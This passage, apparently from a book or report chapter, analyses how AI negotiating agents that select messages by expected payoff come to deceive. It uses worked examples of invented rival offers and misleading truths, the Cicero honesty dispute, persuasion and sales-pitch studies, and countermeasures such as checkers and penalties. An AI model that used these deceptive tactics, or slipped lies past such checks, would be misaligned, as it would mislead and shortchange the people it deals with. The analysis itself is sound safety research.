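Losing deals isn't always a mistake either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built Bayesian agents in bargaining games with multiple players. The Bayesian agents gained the most, with aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. The expected-payoff formula can account for both results if it counts refusals and values them correctly.

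The estimated payoff doesn't automatically include what happens after the deal. In their negotiation competition, Vaccaro and colleagues asked the agents to rate their experience of each negotiation, and warm agents left better impressions in all the scenarios. People's ratings correlated with those of the AI agents (r = 0.54), so the impressions aren't only a quirk of the model. But the competition didn't measure whether a good impression leads to more business later. A score for one deal leaves out any such effect, as Cicero's filter does.

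Leaving future deals out of the estimated payoff can reverse the ranking of two messages. Suppose a harsh message earns a seller 14 per deal and 80% of buyers return after each deal, while a courteous message earns 12 and 90% return. The harsh message scores higher on a single deal. But if this pattern continues, the seller can expect five deals with each buyer who receives the harsh message, for a total of 70, and ten with each buyer who receives the courteous one, for a total of 120.

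A designer can add the value of future deals to the score, but that value is hard to estimate. In this example, the two messages would be about equally good if 88% of the harshly treated buyers came back instead of 80%. Few sellers know the return rate for each kind of message that precisely, and measuring it takes months. A designer can sensibly use such an estimate to reject drafts that are likely to drive a buyer away for good, but not to rank the rest.

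## Deception and manipulation by agents that select for payoff

A seller who estimated every payoff correctly might still do best by lying, because the expected-payoff formula ranks messages by how the recipient will respond. A false statement can change that response as easily as a true one.

### Lies, misleading truths, silence and pressure

Lying is saying something one knows to be false in order to deceive the listener, a definition Wongkamjan and colleagues take from earlier research on Diplomacy. They treat deception as broader than lying because some top players deliberately deceive others without ever saying anything untrue. A sender can deceive by making a true statement that invites a false conclusion, or by withholding information that would correct a false belief. Manipulation is influencing someone by applying pressure or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons.

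| Conduct | What the seller does | The facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | Writes "another buyer offered 58" | There is no other buyer |
| Misleading by a true statement | Writes "I've never sold one for less than 60" | The seller has never sold one at all |
| Withholding | Doesn't mention the worn-out battery | The buyer assumes that the battery works |
| Manipulation | Writes "your daughter will be so disappointed" | The buyer feels guilty but learns nothing about the item |

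Withholding a reservation value isn't deceptive, because nobody expects a seller to announce it. Silence about the battery is deceptive because the seller knows that the buyer is relying on a false belief. A message can also be manipulative without being false, as with the one about the daughter, who may really be disappointed.

Lying is defined by what the speaker knows and intends, which is hard to establish for a program. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, avoid the problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system meets this definition if it regularly produces false beliefs because its developers optimised it for something other than truth, even if it has no beliefs or goals of its own.

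When an agent selects drafts by expected payoff, a tester can partly check whether a false claim helped the winning draft win. The tester deletes the claim and scores the draft again. If the score drops, the claim helped.

### A false draft with the highest score

Suppose the seller with a cost of 43 has a fourth draft, "another buyer offered 58", in which it asks the buyer to match an offer that doesn't exist. The buyer would accept with probability 0.65. The table also gives the expected gain of a buyer with a budget of 63.

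| Candidate message | Probability that the buyer accepts | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "60 is my lowest" | 0.40 | 6.80 | 1.20 |
| "I can do 55" | 0.70 | 8.40 | 5.60 |
| "50 today" | 0.95 | 6.65 | 12.35 |
| "Another buyer offered 58" | 0.65 | 9.75 | 3.25 |

The seller sends the invented offer because it scores 9.75, compared with 8.40 for the best honest draft. The seller gains 1.35 from this choice and the buyer loses 2.35. Their combined gain falls because they reach a deal less often.

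If the buyer would accept a plain request for 58 half the time, that request would score 7.50, so the false claim adds 2.25 to the seller's expected payoff. The claim doesn't have to be very convincing, because at a price of 58 the false draft beats "I can do 55" whenever the buyer accepts it more than 56% of the time.

The seller was not instructed to deceive, but the expected-payoff formula has no term for truth. The buyer can't see whether the other offer exists, so they respond the same way whether it does or not. An acceptance also counts the same in the formula whether the buyer agrees because the price is good or out of guilt.

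Selection can also make a rare lie common. This can happen, for example, when each draft from a language model has an independent 2% chance of inventing a rival offer, and a draft that does so always scores highest.

| Selection rule | Chance of sending an invented offer |
| --- | --- |
| Send a single draft | 2% |
| Drop the lowest three of eight, then choose at random | 3% |
| Best of 5 | 10% |
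| Best of 8 | 15% |
| Best of 30 | 45% |

A tester who read the model's drafts one by one would find almost all of them honest, but the same model would lie in nearly half of its messages if a selector chose the draft with the highest expected payoff out of every 30.

A deceptive draft is selected by the same arithmetic as a draft that wins because of a flaw in the response model. A more accurate response model stops overrating the flawed drafts, but if a lie really works, the model will identify it more reliably.

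Selection for payoff has already produced deception that nobody programmed, such as the feigned interest in worthless items that Lewis and colleagues observed. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as the one by Park and colleagues, argues that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. "Inevitably" seems too strong for a payoff selector, which can send a lie only if the language model drafts one and no other filter removes it, as happens with the seller in the example.

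### The dispute over Cicero

Bakhtin and colleagues say that controlling Cicero's dialogue through its planner made the agent "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They attribute this mainly to Cicero basing each message on the action it intends to play that turn.

Cicero could learn to promise what it intended, even from players who often lied, because of how its training messages were labelled. If a human player promised support and then attacked, the labelling model would usually still label the message with support, because it was given the conversation only up to the promise. The dialogue model therefore learned to promise support when its intent included support.

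Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion, calling it "an expert liar". They present three kinds of evidence:

- **A planned betrayal.** Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
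- **Broken agreements.** In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement.
- **A false personal story.** Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

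### Promises that Cicero didn't keep

The broken agreements don't show that Cicero lied when it made them. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the turn ends. It can therefore make a promise that matches its plan, then change the plan before the turn ends.

Cicero has a weak tendency to stick to what the conversation suggests. If the conversation makes keeping a promise 90 times as likely as breaking it, keeping it gets a bonus of only 0.0135 of the final score when Cicero chooses its orders. This is about a fifth of the value of one supply centre in the earlier scoring example. Cicero will break the promise if doing so improves its expected score by more than this bonus.

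A person who changes their mind after making a promise hasn't lied, but most people would say they should warn the other party. Cicero has no rule requiring it to give such a warning. If it writes to the other player again, the value filter tends to reject drafts that reveal an attack. Cicero can then end up withholding its change of plan from a player who still relies on the promise, even if the promise was honest when made.

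The planned betrayal is harder to defend. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind about England, because it arranged the attack with Germany before offering England protection. This argument would be convincing if Cicero were a person, because a person can keep one plan in mind through several conversations.

Cicero's planner chooses actions only for the current turn. For later turns, Bakhtin and colleagues use a model that predicts what people in a similar conversation would intend. It makes a separate prediction for each pair of players. Cicero could therefore discuss a future attack with Germany and promise future protection to England without comparing the two. The intents also consist of definite orders, so they can't represent a promise to defend England if someone attacks.

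This weakens both the charge that Cicero's deception is premeditated and the claim that Cicero is honest. Cicero may promise something about next year without having a plan, and the recipient has no way of knowing that.

Cicero also doesn't calculate how a message will affect later turns, so it can't have worked out that a promise now would leave England exposed next year. It can calculate a message's effect within the current turn, so if it planned to attack the North Sea that turn, the value filter would have favoured any draft that made England less likely to defend it. Checking whether this happened would require knowing the intent Cicero used when it wrote to England, which can't be determined from the messages alone.

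The two groups also judge honesty differently. Bakhtin and colleagues compare a message with the plan behind it, while Park and colleagues look at the pattern of behaviour over a game. "Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero says about its orders for the current turn, but not its promises in general. "Expert liar" suggests a long-term scheme that Cicero's planner couldn't have produced.

Park and colleagues also quote one of Cicero's developers as saying that Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies. This is hard to accept in any ordinary sense, since the planner can choose to attack an ally whenever the payoff is high enough.

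The girlfriend story probably came from the language model rather than the planner. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often chat about theirs. They blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to reduce such inventions, including "timezone" and "internet". The story was false, and it could have made the player more confident that Cicero was human. The researchers chose not to tell players about the AI until after the games, partly to see whether it could pass as a person.

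### How Cicero's filters favour silence

When Cicero plans an attack, its intent check rejects drafts that deny the attack, such as "I won't move to the North Sea", and its value filter gives low scores to drafts that reveal it. A draft that doesn't mention the North Sea can pass both, so together the filters favour withholding the plan over lying about it.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe withholding information as a normal part of Diplomacy, in which good communication "exercises discretion about the information revealed", and most players would agree. But by the definition Park and colleagues use, silence can also be deceptive if it regularly keeps others in a false belief that benefits Cicero.

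The intent check also lets some lies through. In the sample used to tune it, about 0.9% of the messages that passed still contradicted Cicero's intent. At 128 messages per game, that is about one contradiction in each game. Other filters may catch some, and not every contradiction deceives anyone.

The check may be weakest when a lie would be most useful. If its threshold of 0.005 refers to the absolute fall in the planned action's probability, as the description suggests, a probability that starts at 0.004 can't fall far enough to trigger a rejection, and even a flat denial of the plan would pass. Surprise attacks typically start with a low probability. For such attacks, Cicero's honesty would depend on the language model not writing the denial.

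### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured deception in the 24 games they ran with people and copies of Cicero. A program extracted the moves players promised in their messages and compared them with the orders they gave. It counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised or agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
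| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |

By this count, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. However, in a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments reported by the counting program were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If these error rates are the same for all senders, the true rates are about 0.55% for Cicero and 1.1% for people. The error rates may differ, since Cicero's messages are more about specific moves than people's are.

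The count includes innocent changes of plan. In one example from the paper, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but instead moves to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this because England may still be acting on the agreement. But the program can't detect a broken promise of alliance that names no moves, or an attack that a player never mentioned. The low rate for Cicero therefore supports the Cicero paper's claim about specific promises, but it doesn't measure how often the agent keeps quiet about its plans, which the value filter encourages.

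The human players suspected Cicero of lying much more than the count would justify. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But these suspicions are poor evidence of lying. Players marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but the senders had labelled only five of those as lies. Senders labelled 45 of the 2,276 messages as lies, so marking 162 at random would have found about three.

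People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, or 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people. (The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6% because it divides both counts by all the messages that people sent.) Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. That expectation was reasonable, since Cicero doesn't plan for long-term relationships.

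### Selecting replies for persuasion

Cicero combines selection with several other filters, so it is hard to isolate how selection affects honesty. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. The AI system in that study chose among candidate messages by their predicted effect on the recipient. Its task was political persuasion rather than bargaining, so it had no price to negotiate and no private information about a deal.

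In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models that tried to change their opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change.

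With two open Llama models, selection rewarded only changes in opinion. It moved opinions a further 2.32 points but also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Training the models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points and persuasion by only 0.26, an increase that could be due to chance. Accuracy therefore fell with selection, but not with every method of learning from successful persuasion.

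The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The most persuasive models and prompts were generally those that produced the most factual claims, and selection added 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. When they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it didn't become more persuasive.

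The selector probably chose replies that contained more information, and those replies also contained more errors. These errors aren't lies like the invented rival offer, which helps the seller because it is false, but a wrong statistic still misinforms anyone who believes it. A designer who looked only for deliberate lies would miss this problem.

There was also little sign that persuasion worked by finding each person's weak points. Giving the models personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points on average. Asking the models for facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy in the study, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. People also rated Yu and colleagues' donation chatbot as less manipulative when it used planning. Selecting messages for influence can favour reasons, or at least things that look like reasons, when those work best on the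 recipient.

Selection had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding about 0.63 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, which left the selector less to choose from. If so, a lack of variety limits a negotiator's choice of both good and deceptive drafts, and methods that add variety could restore both.

All these models date from May 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared newer AI systems with elite debaters, including four world champions, and concluded that the AI was more persuasive. AI systems' ability to influence people has grown since the 2025 experiments, but this comparison doesn't show how much selection for payoff contributed.

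### Training on the pitches that customers prefer

A developer can also apply the selection during training, so that the model learns to write messages that would have won. El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) tried this with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For the sales test, two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of pitches for electronic products sold on Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who each chose one pitch from the pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of the two pitches.

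Simulated customers chose between a pitch from the trained model and one from the original, and their choices were used to measure sales. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations.

| Model and training | How often customers chose the trained model's pitch | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
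| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of the training. One version gained 6.3 points in sales and increased misrepresentation by 5.7% relative to the original model. The other gained 5.9 points in sales and increased misrepresentation by 14.0%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The sales figures don't represent actual purchases.

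If El and Zou evaluated one pitch for each of their 1,024 test products, that is a rise from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. The largest increase, for Qwen, is from about 9 to 15. Any one difference this small could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the measured harms rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across the sales, election and social media tests, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The other two comparisons measured Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both kinds of training.

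The misrepresentations also can't explain most of the increase in sales. The share of misleading pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if all the extra misleading pitches won every time instead of half the time, they would add only 0.16 points to the share of pitches that customers chose, which actually rose by 5.9 points. Most of the improvement in the persuasion experiments apparently came from something else too.

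Some of it may have come from claims too vague to count as false. In one example, the original model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning the material. After training on the preferred pitches, it wrote that the case was made of "high-quality materials". After training on the customers' thoughts as well, it called the case "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description doesn't mention silicone. Only the silicone claim clearly invents a fact, but "high-quality materials" can also lead buyers to expect something the description doesn't support.

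El and Zou checked one of the sales results with people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's average preference very well here. Training on a simulated audience can evidently teach a model to influence real people.

None of these pitches involved bargaining. A negotiator has more to gain from a direct lie, because it often knows things the other party can't check, such as its own reservation value or whether another buyer exists. It is therefore risky to assume that false statements in bargaining would only be a by-product of selection.

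### Worse deals that people don't notice

People may not realise that they have lost money to a better negotiator. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Each had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone.

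The agents negotiated in four versions of the market. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that participants actually exchanged the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

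For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences for items with a median price of $12. One broken bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller.

The participants then rated the deals without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

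In Project Deal, Anthropic compared two models, not different ways of choosing among draft messages, and the report gives no measurements of deception. The stronger model could have got better prices by asking for more at the start, as it did with a lab-grown ruby that it listed at $60 and Haiku listed at $40. The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling, or to prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. Selecting aggressive messages might still have an effect, because a selector can save them for recipients who are likely to give in, instead of changing the style of every message as an instruction does.

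The agents made some things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one wrote that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online, much as Cicero's language model did when it mentioned a girlfriend. The outing was free, so the story had no obvious effect on the terms.

The ratings suggest that customer complaints would be an unreliable way to detect a deceptive negotiator. If people don't notice that their agent got $27 less for the same bicycle, they are even less likely to notice that the other side made up a rival offer.

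## Constraints on the sender and responses of the recipient

The designer of an agent that selects messages by expected payoff can limit which messages it sends. Recipients who know how such agents select messages can believe them less, look for lies, or punish broken agreements.

### Removing false drafts before ranking

A designer can have a checker look for false statements in every draft and let the selector rank only the drafts that pass. In the price example, the checker removes the two false drafts, "another buyer offered 58" and "60 is my lowest". The seller then sends "I can do 55" and gives up 1.35 of expected gain.

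The checker needs access to the facts. An agent working for the seller can search the seller's correspondence for rival offers, which the buyer can't do. But there may be no record to check a claim like "these go up in price every spring" against. If the checker removes everything it can't confirm, it will also remove a lot of harmless talk, but letting such claims through allows the selector to choose untested ones.

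Selection also magnifies the checker's mistakes. In the earlier example, where 2% of drafts invent a rival offer, best-of-30 sends one 45% of the time. A checker that catches nine out of ten reduces this to about 6%, which is still about 30 times the rate for a single checked draft (0.2%). The calculation assumes that the checker misses lies at random. If it always misses a certain kind of lie, a larger pool will usually contain one.

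Deception that involves no false statement passes the checker. Suppose the seller has a draft saying "I've never sold one for less than 60, but I'd take 58", which is true because the seller has never sold one. If the buyer would accept with probability 0.60, this draft scores 9.00, more than the honest draft's 8.40, so the seller only replaces the lie with a misleading truth. Silence about the worn-out battery and the remark about the disappointed daughter also pass.

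### Subtracting a penalty from the score

Instead of removing suspect drafts, the selector can lower their scores:

$$S_{\beta}(m) = S(m) - \beta\, D(m)$$

Here $S(m)$ is the expected payoff, $D(m)$ measures how deceptive the draft is on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for deception. If the invented offer has $D = 1$, it scores below "I can do 55" only if the penalty exceeds 1.35.

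That threshold depends on the stakes. If every amount in the example were ten times as large, the lie would be worth 13.5 more than honesty, and a penalty of 2 would no longer stop it. A designer can scale the penalty to the money at stake, or make it work like a filter by setting it so high that no deceptive draft can be chosen.

A penalty is more useful than a filter when the checker is unsure, because a filter can only keep or discard a draft. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and $D$ is the checker's probability that a draft contains a lie. A probability of 30% lowers the invented offer's score from 9.75 to 6.75, which is enough to reject it, while a probability of 5% lowers an honest draft's score by only 0.5.

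The penalty applies only to what $D$ measures. If $D$ only counts false statements, the true but misleading statement about past sales receives no penalty. To penalize it, the designer has to measure what the recipient comes to believe.

### Measuring false beliefs instead of false statements

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose such a measure, which they call belief misalignment. They list $k$ facts that matter to the listener, such as whether a house has a garage, and write the truth as a vector $\phi$ of zeros and ones. A language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability the listener gives to each fact. The measure is

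$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b^{n} \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^{0} \rVert_1\right)$$

where $b^{0}$ holds the listener's beliefs at the start, $b^{n}$ holds them after the speaker's $n$ messages, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. $R$ is positive if the conversation has moved the listener away from the truth.

For example, a buyer starts at 50% on each of five facts, for a total distance of 2.5. The seller truthfully describes the garden and the new kitchen, and the buyer becomes certain of both. There is no garage, but the seller says "parking has never been a problem here", which is true because the street is usually empty, and the buyer's probability of a garage rises to 90%. All of the seller's statements are true, but the buyer's measured error about the garage increases by 0.4.

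But the two honest descriptions reduced the distance by 1.0, so the total falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and the seller gets a good score overall. Scoring each fact separately would prevent this kind of offsetting. The seller can also withhold information without penalty. If the buyer assumed from the start that the battery works and the seller never mentions the battery, the belief doesn't change and adds nothing to $R$.

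A selector could use the predicted change in belief as its $D$. If the invented offer raises the probability the buyer assigns to a rival from 10% to 60%, $D$ is 0.5 and the penalty weight has to exceed 2.7. This approach requires a list of relevant facts and a good model of the recipient's beliefs, which the response-model experiments showed are hard to estimate.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared belief misalignment with the judgments of 20 people, who rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.79, and a count of false statements at 0.61. A simpler measure, how much the listener's beliefs changed in either direction, reached 0.74. With only 60 conversations, the gap between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

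### How deceptive the tested models were

The conversations covered four tasks. A seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide the books, hats and balls from the game that Lewis and colleagues designed. A judge model with access to the facts marked about 26% of the speakers' messages as deceptive on average, but the share was 12% in nutrition advice and 40% in the division game.

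The division game, a bargaining task, had the highest share of deceptive messages but the lowest average belief misalignment (0.36 on a rescaled range from 0 to 1). The negotiators may have told many lies that had little effect on beliefs. If the rescaling is even, a score of 0.5 means that the listener ended up as far from the truth as before, so 0.36 would mean that the listener's beliefs had moved closer to the truth.

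Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, didn't reliably reduce misalignment. In the house task it raised the larger Llama 3.1 model's misalignment from 0.20 to 0.67. In the division game, the smaller model's misalignment fell from 0.33 to 0.16 and the larger model's stayed at 0.31. Abdulhai and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models often become more deceptive in this game as well, but these Llama figures, which are their own, don't support that. Telling models to maximise their payoff in the division game markedly lowered misalignment. Such an instruction is much weaker than a selector that compares scored drafts, so this doesn't show that selection would be harmless.

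### Training a model to mislead less

The researchers then trained the small Llama model on the house task with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Rewarding the model at the end of a conversation lets it learn about false impressions that build up over several messages, which a check on single messages can miss.

| Version of the small Llama model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
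| --- | --- | --- |
| Before instruction tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, rewarded for the task and for low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, rewarded for low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are two training algorithms. The paper's headline reduction of 77.6% is from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for PPO. This result is for one small model on one task, trained with a reward for low misalignment alone. The row that combines the two aims, as a selector with a penalty would, shows a smaller reduction, to 0.29.

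Task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance didn't suffer significantly. Honesty may not be the reason for the drop, because the version trained only to succeed at the task also ended at 0.40. The training may have failed to preserve the model's skill. Imitating the filtered conversations nearly halved misalignment relative to the instruction-tuned model with almost no loss of task reward, so a designer should probably try that first.

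The researchers evaluated the training with the same measure it was designed to lower, so some of the gain may come from tailoring messages to the model that estimates beliefs. Asking models to be honest did not work reliably. When prompted to be truthful, the larger Llama model worsened from 0.67 to 0.75, while Google's Gemma 2 improved from 0.48 to 0.33.

### Basing messages on the real plan

Cicero wrote each message from the action it planned to take, then discarded drafts that made the plan look less likely. This method requires a plan that actually controls the agent's behaviour. If a language model writes down a plan but decides again when it acts, it has no such plan to check its messages against.

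In a price negotiation, a seller agent's plan could include the lowest offer it will accept in the next round. If that is 55, the check can remove "60 is my lowest" because it contradicts the plan. "Another buyer offered 58" passes because it isn't about what the seller will do. The check also doesn't catch silence or promises that go beyond the plan, and it can't prevent the seller from changing its plan later.

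An agent could also make "60 is my lowest" true by planning to refuse anything less. If a buyer then offered only 55, the agent would have to refuse and lose what it would have gained from the sale.

| Constraint | What it must be able to check | What passes through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing false drafts | Statements against the facts | Misleading truths, silence, pressure, missed lies |
| Penalty for false statements | The same, but with degrees of suspicion | The same, plus lies that gain more than the penalty |
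| Penalty for false beliefs | What the recipient believes about each relevant fact | Silence, facts missing from the list, pressure |
| Basing messages on the plan | Messages against intended actions | Lies about facts, later changes of plan, silence |

These constraints work well together. A checker with access to the seller's records can catch the invented offer, and a comparison with the plan can catch the false lowest price. None of them reliably catches omissions, so a designer who wants the agent to mention the battery needs a separate rule requiring it.

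### How much a biased sender can credibly say

A recipient who knows that the sender picks messages for its own benefit won't simply believe them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse a well-informed sender who sends a message to a recipient, whose action then determines both payoffs. They show that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

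In one version of the standard example, only a contractor knows how many hours a job needs, and every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A client chooses how many hours to pay for and wants to match the need exactly. The contractor wants to be paid for ten hours more than the job needs. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours paid for and the hours it wants.

Honest reporting of exact hours can't last. If the client believed every figure, a contractor with a 40-hour job would say 50. A client who expected this would subtract ten, and the contractor would then say 60. But the contractor can credibly say whether the job is above or below 30 hours. A client who hears "below 30" pays for 15 hours, the middle of that interval, and one who hears "above 30" pays for 65.

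With a 20-hour job, the contractor wants 30 hours. It tells the truth because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. With a 35-hour job, it wants 45 hours, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so it again tells the truth. With a job of exactly 30 hours, it wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

In general, let the facts run from 0 to 1, let the sender's bias be $b$, and let the dividing point be $a$. The recipient chooses $a/2$ after the low message and $(1+a)/2$ after the high one. A sender at the dividing point wants $a + b$ and must find the two actions equally good, so

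$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

At $b = 0.1$ the dividing point is 0.3, as with the contractor. At $b = 0.25$ it reaches zero, so the low interval disappears and no message carries information. By the same calculation, with $N$ messages each interval must be $4b$ longer than the one below it. The intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

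| Bias | Most messages that can carry distinct information |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | None |

The more the sender's and recipient's interests differ, the less the sender can credibly say, no matter how many sentences its language model can write. The sender may communicate less than this limit allows, because there is always another equilibrium in which the recipient ignores every message and the sender has no reason to say anything useful.

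The contractor loses from this distrust as well. Both sides' average losses, in squared hours, are:

| What the client learns | Client's loss | Contractor's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 833 | 933 |
| Above or below 30 hours | 308 | 408 |
| The exact number | 0 | 100 |

A contractor that could prove it always gives the exact number would cut its own loss from 408 to 100. An honesty filter can therefore benefit the sender, but only if recipients can verify that the sender uses it. Once the contractor has seen a particular job, it would still prefer to exaggerate, so recipients have no more reason to believe an unverified promise of honesty than any other message.

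### Buyers who ignore claims about rivals

Interests differ more in a price negotiation, because every seller wants a higher price whatever the facts are. If a claim about a rival offer has no downside and helps any seller who makes it, they will all make it, and buyers will learn nothing from it.

If buyers have learned to ignore such claims, they accept "another buyer offered 58" half the time, just as they would a plain request for 58. That message then scores 7.50, so "I can do 55", which scores 8.40, is chosen without any filter or penalty.

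Lying can be unprofitable even if some buyers believe the claim. Suppose lying is profitable only when more than 56% of buyers accept. If those who believe the claim accept with probability 0.65 and the others with probability 0.50, the acceptance rate exceeds 56% only when more than 40% of buyers believe it.

The seller's response model must also have learned the discount. A model trained on earlier, more trusting buyers would still predict 65%, and the selector would keep sending the lie. The seller would expect 9.75 per negotiation but earn 7.50, which is 0.90 less than honesty would earn. The remaining trusting buyers would keep overpaying. Updating the model with recent replies would eventually correct the error, and the randomised test described earlier would reveal it more directly.

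Distrust also hurts sellers who tell the truth. If one seller in ten really has a rival offer and all ten claim one, a buyer should give the claim a 10% chance of being true. If the buyer knows that every seller uses a checker that blocks nine out of ten false claims, that chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%.

### What silence reveals when lying is impossible

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two groups. In cheap-talk models like the contractor's, the sender can say anything. In the other group, which began with papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, information is verifiable, and the sender can withhold it but not lie. A perfect filter for false statements would put the sender in the second group. A moderate penalty falls between the two because it discourages lying but doesn't prevent it.

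Withholding works less well on a recipient who knows that the sender can't lie. Suppose a used electric bicycle is equally likely to be worth 30, 40, 50 or 60 to the buyer, depending on its battery. The seller knows the battery's condition and can either report it truthfully or say nothing. If every seller said nothing, the buyer would value the bicycle at the average, 45. Sellers whose bicycles are worth 50 or 60 would then do better to report the condition. The average among the silent sellers' bicycles would fall to 35, so sellers whose bicycles are worth 40 would report too, and the buyer would value a silent seller's bicycle at 30.

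This argument works only if the buyer knows about the filter and knows that the seller has tested the battery. If the buyer thinks the seller might not know the battery's condition, a seller who knows of a fault can stay silent and pass as ignorant. Many buyers also won't think through these steps, so this example is a reason to publicise a filter, but not to replace a duty to disclose with one.

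### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

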